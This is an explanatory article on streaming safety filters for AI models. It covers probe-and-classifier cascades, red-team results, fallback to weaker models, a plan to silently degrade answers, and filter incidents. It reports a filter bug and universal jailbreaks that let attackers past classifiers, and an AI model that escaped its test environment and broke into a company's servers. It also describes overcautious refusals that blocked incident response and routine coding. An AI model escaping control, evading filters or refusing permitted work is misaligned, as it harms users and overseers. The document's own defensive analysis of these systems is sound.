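| Chunk size | Delay before the first text, if held back | Harmful text exposed, if released first | Checks per response |
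|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.4 seconds | up to 20 tokens | 50 |
| 50 tokens | 1.2 seconds | up to 60 tokens | 10 |
| 200 tokens | 4.2 seconds | up to 210 tokens | 3 |
| Whole response | 10.2 seconds | all 500 tokens | 1 |

Smaller chunks improve both figures, but only while the checks can keep up. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes ten tokens in 0.2 seconds, which is how long a check takes. With chunks of fewer than ten tokens, the checks would fall behind unless the operator ran several at once.

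After the first chunk, holding text back need not slow the response much, because the filter can check one chunk while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues estimated the saving by replaying stored responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and assuming each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a response. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds, for the final check, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, slightly faster than the filter could check one, and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures are simulated, and the delay would be longer on a busy service if checks had to queue for a processor.

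The better choice depends on how much harm a few words can do. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many detailed answers, so 60 tokens of one answer would help them little. A person's home address fits in fewer than 60 tokens, so the filter should hold the text back if the model starts to reveal one.

Microsoft offers both options on its Azure OpenAI service. By default, the service buffers the response, filters the buffered text and releases it or returns an error, according to documentation quoted in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Customers can instead choose the "Asynchronous Filter", which checks text that the user can already see. Microsoft then guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, after which the stream stops. In English, 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50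 tokens a second.

The default delay is long enough to annoy developers. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, and passes on users' advice to switch to the Asynchronous Filter. The person who started the forum thread switched and reported a dramatic improvement. Switching carries a legal risk as well as a safety risk, because Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flags after release. In both modes, customers pay for the tokens that the model generated before the filter stopped it.

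The software that stops a flagged response can also fail. While people were attacking Anthropic's prototype in 2024 and 2025, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the response. An operator therefore needs to test what reaches the user's screen as well as the classifier's scores.

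### A probe inside the guarded model

A filter could check every token with little extra compute if it reused work that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes very little compute.

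The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic computes, at token *t*,

*pₜ* = σ(*W* · *ψₜ* + *b*).

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The sum inside the brackets, called the logit and written *zₜ* below, can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes about 0.98, and −4 becomes about 0.02.

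The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, that is about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many. But the probe's weights work only for the model whose activations it was trained on.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual way of training such a probe. They first averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

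*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16.

Without averaging logits across tokens, one odd token could stop a harmless response. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +10. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.9999, but the average over all 16 is about −3.1, which gives a probability of about 0.04. Averaging also delays the reaction to real harm. If the logits change from −4 to +4 and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero, or 0.16 seconds at 50 tokens a second. In tests, averaging over 16 tokens worked about best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

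In use, the probe replaces this with an exponential moving average,

*mₜ* = *αzₜ* + (1 − *α*)*mₜ₋₁*,

where *α* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each new logit shifts the running average a little, and older ones gradually fade. The server then has to store only one number per response, where the 16-token window would require it to keep the last 16 logits. The researchers didn't try the moving average in training, because the simple window already worked well and was easy to program.

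### Why a harmless opening should score as harmless

The second change is to how training penalises mistakes. Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. For example, two responses might open with the same paragraph about the chemistry of chlorine, after which one explains how swimming pools stay clean and the other explains how to make a weapon.

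Ordinary training would compare the score at every token with the label of the whole exchange. The penalty for a score of *p* is −ln *p* if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "harmless". The shared opening occurs once with each label, so its total penalty is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. The probe would therefore learn to give the opening paragraph a score of 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

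This might be a reasonable forecast of how the response will end, but it is a bad basis for stopping one. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*).

The sum in the denominator covers every scored position in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The total penalty is the sum of each token's ordinary penalty times its weight. The constant *τ* controls how unequal the weights are. A very large *τ* makes them all equal, as in ordinary training, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest score. The researchers used *τ* = 1.

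Suppose the weapons response has 100 opening tokens with an averaged logit of −4, followed by 20 harmful tokens at +4. The opening tokens together receive less than 0.2% of the weight, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring them as harmless, provided that it scores the later tokens as harmful.

Now suppose the swimming-pool response has 119 tokens scoring −4 and one scoring +4. That one token receives about 96% of the weight, so training pushes its score down hard. This fits how the probe is used, where one high score is enough to interrupt a response.

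To address the same problem, Sharma and colleagues began with ordinary training for their 2025 output classifier and gradually switched to penalising the highest score so far. When Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe this way, it let more attacks through than it did with their weighted average.

They tested the finished probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of the model. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. This nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a smaller one. Using fewer of the model's layers gave worse results. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it would be a poor choice as the only filter on a service for chemists.

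### Combining the probe with a second classifier

Anthropic's production system combines the probe with an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text of the exchange. The probe watches every response. When its score passes a threshold, the system runs the external classifier, which is built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

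For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 0.75. The classifier's negative score lowers the result but doesn't fully cancel the probe's positive one.

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the same attack attempts, the probe's rankings matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than a second external classifier's did, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. The exact weights probably matter little, since equal weights did almost as well in the tests.

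### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges the first one flags. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. A miss at the first stage is more serious because, in a simple cascade, the second stage never receives the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

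The cost is easy to work out. Let 1 be the cost of running the second stage on all traffic. If the first stage costs *k* and passes on a share *e* of exchanges of average length, the cascade costs

*k* + *e*.

Anthropic's first cascade used two external classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore needed about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of that total, so the obvious next step was to reduce its compute.

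The probe itself uses almost no compute, and it escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the older cascade's 0.43. Almost all of that compute goes to escalated exchanges, so if a wave of suspicious requests doubled the escalated share, the total would roughly double too. In the older cascade, doubling the 10% escalated share would have raised the total by less than a quarter.

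Anthropic also reports that the production system uses 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the cascade. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software, so the cascade itself roughly halved what remained. Adding the probe then reduced compute by another factor of eight.

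### Results on live traffic and under attack

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the production system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. The system would have stopped 0.05% of the traffic. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated was flagged. At these rates, on a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the system would escalate 550,000 and stop 5,000.

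People also attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight test questions, and it took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

The table compares this system with Anthropic's three earlier designs.

| System | Cost relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
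|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly costs less, but the gain in security is much less certain. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the first cascade, 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for both cascades by replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in the new system's favour.

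Paid attackers also miss some jailbreaks. In the same kind of test, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got past the first cascade and produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. At 10 million exchanges a day, it would refuse about 1,400 more than the first cascade. Anthropic accepted this in return for an eightfold saving.

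### Two refusal rates for the older design

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is about a third lower than the 0.073% their own table gives for the older design. They compare it instead with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which suggests a reduction of nearly 90%.

The two numbers measure different things in different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, which came to 19 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample. Their classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of traffic refused during the first week of production by a later implementation of the same two-classifier design, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

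The paper does not explain the gap, but the thresholds are the most likely reason. Sharma and colleagues set limits on WildChat refusals that were at least five times looser than the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed the later implementation. The scope of the rules cannot account for the difference, since broader rules would normally stop more traffic. Chance may have contributed, because the older figure depends on 19 conversations. The better baseline for judging what the new design achieved is 0.073%, although it also comes from a different period and a different model's traffic.

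### Streaming guards outside the large companies

Academic and industrial researchers have published several streaming guards that operators could add to their own models. Most try to handle the problem of incomplete text, but they define success differently.

Yu and colleagues measured how soon their sentence-level guard flags a harmful response. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, which scores every token, averaged about 70% and 9.3% on the same sets. Depending on the test set, the sentence-level guard read between 5% and 27% of a harmful response before flagging it. It probably had an advantage on one of the sets, StreamSafe, which the researchers built alongside its training data, but it also did better than Qwen3Guard on the other four.

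Counting sentences from the start of the response does not show whether the guard reacted to harmful text or to a suspicious opening. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses and compared those positions with the points where three guards intervened. Of these, the token-trained guards Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B tended to intervene before anything harmful had appeared. A guard that intervenes this early may be reacting to keywords that also occur in harmless responses, although stopping a response that is about to become harmful does no damage in itself.

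Fang and colleagues blame the token-by-token labels used in training. Their own guard doesn't use these labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers compared safe and unsafe examples, kept the features that best distinguished them (typically 32), and scored each token by adding up those features' activity. The guard intervened close to the positions that people had marked. However, the harmful passage was easy to locate in all 300 responses, so the result may not hold for harm that builds up gradually.

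Fang and colleagues report that their guard had an average F1 score of 84.3 on responses, against 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. F1 combines the share of harmful responses that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Nearly all of the improvement came from one test set, SafeRLHF. On another, BeaverTails, their guard scored 81.2 and the best rival scored 84.6.

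Wang and colleagues add a second check to catch false alarms from a token-level guard. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts roughly how the response will continue, reasons about the whole response and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o as the guarded model, the second check reduced wrongful stops on deliberately sensitive but harmless prompts from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

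The second check runs while the model keeps writing, and the measured total delays were similar to those of the original guard. But the check's reasoning takes time, and the user sees any text the application releases before it finishes. An operator could prevent this by holding back text after the first flag. Most responses would still stream normally, because only flagged ones would pause.

### From test sets to real users

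The false-alarm rate of 7.41% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because safety test sets concentrate on sensitive subjects. If the 7.41% rate did apply to 10 million harmless exchanges a day, it would mean 741,000 wrong stops. The rate also varies widely between test sets. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream raised false alarms on 3.8% of safe responses in one set and 15.3% in another.

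The responses in a test set can also differ from what the guarded model would write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kelp* that many sets contain text by older models or by people, so a good score does not show how much harm a guard would prevent in use. They had ten open models answer prompts from four safety test sets, which produced 268,000 labelled exchanges, and trained a small guard that reads the guarded model's activations. The guard added less than half a millisecond per token. A model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so users would not notice the delay.

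Using the guarded model's own responses makes a test more realistic, but the prompts still come from safety test sets. Wang and colleagues also generated fresh responses from the models they guarded, and they say that real conversations and longer contexts still need testing. Yu and colleagues' delay figures come from replayed responses, not from a service under load.

Anthropic found that a cascade of probe and external classifier saved less compute on live traffic than on stored attack exchanges. On the stored exchanges, the cascade could outperform the external classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the cascade used about one-eighteenth of the compute.

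An operator that adopts one of the published guards should therefore run it in shadow mode first and set the threshold on its own traffic. A few weeks would give a reliable flag rate and a realistic measure of delay. The operator would learn little about how many attacks the guard misses, because attacks are too rare in ordinary traffic, so it would still have to pay people to attack the system.

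## What the system does when the filter fires

A classifier only produces a score. When the score passes the threshold, other software takes an action the operator chose in advance, which can differ by subject or product. When harm is rare, most flags are mistakes, so the action should disrupt harmless users as little as possible. It should also give attackers little useful information, and these two aims often conflict.

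| Action | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What a malicious user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer, though they can rephrase or look elsewhere | That this wording fails and another might not |
| Cut the response off | The rest of the answer | Roughly which passage triggered the filter |
| Replace or mask the text | The masked details, or the whole answer | Little, if the replacement message is generic |
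| Send the request to a less capable model | The difference in quality between the two models | That the filter fired, plus whatever the weaker model answers |
| Ask for verification | Time and some privacy, and access if they don't qualify | Which credentials to fake or steal |
| Log the exchange for review | Some privacy | Nothing, until the operator acts on the log |
| Restrict the account | Some or all use of the service, including for harmless work | That it is time to open another account |

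Refusal does the most damage when someone needs an answer at once. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty* that the cloud model Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate the break-in. Switching to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, delayed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, points out that attackers don't face this delay because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse them.

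Cutting off a response causes more trouble in automated work than in chat. A reader can see that half an answer is incomplete, but a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) may leave a program half changed. OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the error for a stopped request can arrive mid-stream. Developers therefore need software that can discard or undo what it has already received.

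Logging doesn't interrupt the user, but it also doesn't block or change the flagged response. It is useful against attacks that span many requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety, to record every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses that can't let a supplier keep their data. These customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves.

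### Fallback in Claude Fable 5

Fallback means sending a stopped request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, on requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than no answer.

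According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), what the system does when the filter fires depends on the product. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, it passes the request to the latest Opus model and tells the user which model it used. The Messages API, the interface that developers build on, blocks the request by default and returns a reason in a fixed category that software can read. Developers can retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and log an event each time.

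Blocking by default probably suits developers better than it would suit chat users. A company that has tested its product on one model may not want a different model to answer its customers without warning. But a block can ruin a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave a zero to each task in which Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened. On Anthropic's other tests, an Opus model completed the tasks that the safeguards diverted.

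With fallback, an attacker loses only what the stronger model could have added, so the operator must be able to accept the fallback model's own answers. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with fallback scored about the same as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests with blocking instead, Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Some requests should not be answered by any model, so Anthropic keeps a separate, narrower set of classifiers on all its recent frontier models. These classifiers block harmful chemical and biological requests outright.

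The right fallback model can also differ by subject. In the published tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 handled the diverted cybersecurity tasks and the newer Opus 5 handled the biology tasks.

Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with a flag rate per exchange. If a typical session had 20 exchanges, and each affected session had one fallback, the rate per exchange would be at most 0.25%, or up to five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's earlier weapons filter. A higher rate is plausible given Fable 5's wide safety margin. The day after launch, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever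 seen*.

Fallback gave that reader an answer from a model that can explain protein, whereas a refusal would have made them look it up elsewhere. Fallback therefore makes a wide margin much easier for casual users to tolerate. It helps specialists less, because they often chose the stronger model for exactly the questions that the filter diverts.

### The dispute over hidden degradation

Fable 5 launched on Tuesday, June 9, 2026 with one more safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. It covered work such as building the systems that train these models and designing the chips they run on. For these requests, Anthropic did not plan to use fallback. The system card's original text, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes, describes three ways of making Fable 5 less effective instead:

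- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of weights, leaving most of the model as it was.

Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers. The system card stated that the intervention would be "not visible to the user", a phrase Fortune (2026) highlighted in its report on the reaction.

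Anthropic said it worried that Claude would help other developers build dangerous systems faster without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical restriction would also stop Claude from helping those most willing to break the terms.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics warned that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model, or use it for AI research in the public interest. Others felt a tool should either do a task or tell the user it won't. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filter was already interfering with its work on running models efficiently. If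 so, the filter affected much more than the few large training projects Anthropic had described.

Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic backed down and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other subjects, and that the API would return a reason. It also apologised, telling Wired that it had made the wrong trade-off. The system card's revised text, dated June 11, keeps the restriction and the reasons for it, since those reasons only supported limiting the model's help, which visible fallback also does.

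### Whether users should know

The best argument for hiding an intervention is that feedback helps attackers. People who know which attempts failed can improve the next one, as in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration. A rival developer that received weakened code without a warning might waste weeks on it.

But a well-funded rival is also the user most likely to notice a deliberately weakened answer. It can try the same task on another model or from a second account, and it already measures how well its training code performs. Anthropic had publicly announced the safeguard, so rivals knew to check. A student with one account is less likely to check, and may publish a result that relies on a weakened answer.

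Secrecy also prevents the operator from learning about its mistakes, since users can't report a flag they don't know about. It also gives users reason to doubt unaltered answers. Anthropic expected to leave 99.97% of traffic alone, but a user who got a poor answer about machine learning couldn't have known whether it had been altered. In some subjects, hidden changes could be dangerous. If an operator weakened chemistry answers this way, a chemist whose harmless question set off the filter might follow faulty instructions in a laboratory.

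An operator should therefore tell users whenever it replaces or weakens an answer. It can withhold the score, the threshold and the triggering phrase, as Anthropic does when its API returns only a category. Silent logging is easier to justify, provided the operator publishes its policy, because it doesn't change the answer users get.

Some critics still objected after Anthropic made the intervention visible. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, felt that Anthropic was claiming to be the only company fit to do AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy, in which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier development,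 while everyone else could. These objections are about who should be allowed to use the model for AI research, and telling users when the filter fires doesn't resolve them.

### Rerouting and account limits at OpenAI

OpenAI had introduced its own fallback in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and reroute high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company began by checking whole accounts and planned to check single requests instead in most cases. If the monitors mistakenly flag one of a developer's 200 daily requests, a request-level check reroutes only that request, while an account-level check reroutes all the developer's requests until OpenAI lifts the restriction.

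OpenAI intended the rerouting to be visible, but it released the safeguard before the notices were ready. Only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed them, and other products were due to follow within days. In a forum thread, *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user reports noticing on February 12 that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This experience was much like what Anthropic's critics feared.

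As of April, repeated flags could still lead to rerouting for the whole account, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide for developers (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan links to users' reports of false flags during routine user-interface work and a machine-learning competition. He lists login code, network protocols and security tests as common triggers. He advises developers to begin a request by stating a defensive purpose, such as fixing weaknesses before release. This may help, but an attacker can claim the same purpose.

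If suspicious activity on its API passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model, and further requests return an error. A company that builds on the API can send OpenAI a unique identifier for each of its own users. OpenAI can then cut off just the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so one person's behaviour could cause all of a product's customers to lose access. Restrictions last up to seven days, and users who can't wait can appeal through customer support.

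OpenAI also checks and blocks individual requests from organisations whose data it does not retain, likely because it has less to review afterwards without stored traffic.

### Verified access for professionals

A classifier can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one if both ask the same question. Verified access, also called trusted access, adds evidence about who is asking. The operator vets people or organisations, then loosens the filter for the subjects they work on.

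Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology research. The other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist in the programme still can't use Claude to write attack code. Participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. A parallel Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work such as penetration testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission.

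The access programme began well after the filter whose effects it was meant to ease. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented the company's own results from its Mythos and Opus models, while outside scientists were still waiting for an access programme. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Applications have since opened, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An operator that plans to rely on verified access should ideally have it ready when the filter goes live, because the delay otherwise mostly harms professionals.

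OpenAI, for example, vets applicants to its biology programme by asking for proof of identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. A university laboratory can meet these conditions fairly easily, but an independent researcher doing honest work may not be able to. OpenAI gives special access for life-science research only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

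Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing. OpenAI limits the damage from a stolen account in its cybersecurity programme by tying each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Customers must also list the network addresses from which they will use GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cybersecurity model, so a stolen password alone should be of little use.

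Verification does not guarantee uninterrupted access, either. A comment in the *Ask HN* thread describes rerouting that had returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. The operator has to test that the filter applies the exemption, and test again whenever the filter or the verification system changes.

### When a filter update causes the incident

A faulty classifier can stop legitimate work for every customer at once. Suppose a service with 10 million exchanges a day normally flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If an update raises the flag rate to 1%, the filter will stop 100,000 exchanges a day, or more than 4,000 an hour. The language model and its servers may appear to be working normally throughout.

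OpenAI's rerouting appears to have failed in this way after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. A commenter in a discussion started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. This evidence is secondhand, and the comment doesn't include the number of users affected. In its guide, OpenAI acknowledges that harmless work may sometimes trigger the monitors, but describes the affected traffic only as a "very small portion".

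A better-documented case involves a known side effect rather than a bug. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked, as Anthropic had warned. The system notified affected users and sent their requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so they could keep working. If an operator refuses flagged requests outright, a faulty update leaves affected users without a fallback model.

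Filter updates need their own staged release. The operator can first run the new classifier in shadow mode alongside the old one and have people read the exchanges where the two disagree. A canary release comes next, in which the new classifier acts on a small share of traffic while the operator looks for faults.

The canary has to run long enough to distinguish a real change in the flag rate from chance. On 1% of the traffic in the example, a classifier with a 0.05% flag rate would flag about 50 exchanges a day, or two an hour. If an update pushed the rate to 1%, there would be about 42 flags in the first hour, an obvious increase. If it only doubled the rate, there would be about four an hour, which could easily be chance. After a full day, the operator would see a clear increase, with about 100 flags instead of 50.

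Even a full day's total can hide a serious fault in one specialised field. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is about network protocols, and the new classifier blocks all of them. The canary's daily flags would rise from about 50 to 60, which is within normal variation, even though network engineers could no longer use the service for that work. Breaking down flags by subject and customer and adding a button for reporting mistakes would each make the fault much easier to spot.

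If the classifier update turns out to be faulty, the operator can return to the previous version, provided that version is still ready to run. But this also removes any protection the update added. If the new classifier was blocking a jailbreak in active use, it may be safer to keep that classifier and change the action from refusal to fallback until a corrected version is ready.

Rolling back a faulty classifier doesn't lift the account restrictions it caused. Under a seven-day restriction like OpenAI's, a user could remain locked out for most of a week after engineers fix the fault. The operator should record which classifier version produced each flag, so it can find the affected accounts and lift their restrictions without waiting for appeals.

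## Detecting and diagnosing faults that the filter does not catch

A filter misses some harmful exchanges, and it also passes anything that breaks none of its rules, such as code with a subtle error or a polite answer to the wrong question. Operators find these faults by comparing versions, repeating tests, reading complaints and searching their logs, which can take days or weeks. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of doing this after faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and 2026. Neither case involved misuse, but an operator looking for a gap in its safeguards would use many of the same methods and face many of the same obstacles.

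### Comparing versions on live traffic

A canary release is often the first test of a new version under real use. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing the canary with the rest of the service over the same period. Comparing the service before and after a change is riskier, because people may use it differently on a Monday than over the weekend. The operator needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. This raises the error rate for the whole service by only one percentage point, which could pass for ordinary variation, but the fault is obvious in the canary's own figures.

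Canaries are best at catching crashes, error codes and long delays. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but its sample is too small to detect subtle changes. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The share is probably lower for faults in a language model's answers, since a wrong answer usually comes without a delay or an error code.

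An A/B test gives two versions to comparable groups of users and measures what they do, such as whether they finish their tasks. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a clear result can take days or weeks and gives little information about the cause. Users may also like a worse version at first, as they did in OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI gave those good A/B results more weight than some testers' misgivings.

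### Repeating the same test every day

An operator can give the live system the same tasks every day and grade the answers. Anthropic recommends using tasks that the system already passes nearly 100% of the time, because a drop in the pass rate then suggests a fault. It also advises operators to turn user-reported failures into new test tasks.

Outsiders can run such tests too. MarginLab gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 50 programming tasks a day to check whether its quality is declining. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant on one day's 50 tasks. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks.

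The tracker's maker admitted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the daily results were "not super useful" and that larger samples would be expensive. Fifty tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's API prices. A co-author of SWE-bench, a set of programming tests, suggested on the forum running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task.

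In early 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month. An engineer on the Claude Code team replied that a fault was introduced on January 26 and that the team rolled it back on January 28. If the 4% is an average over 30 days, a two-day fault would have had to cut the pass rate by about 60 percentage points to explain the whole drop. Something else, perhaps chance, probably contributed.

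### Complaints and outside tests

Users try far more things than any test set covers, but few report problems and fewer explain what went wrong. The reports that engineers record as incidents are fairly reliable. In Microsoft's data up to February 2024, Chen and colleagues found that 6.6% of generative-AI incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by automatic monitors. But 14.3% of the incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with 9.3% for monitors, whose alerts often name the failing service.

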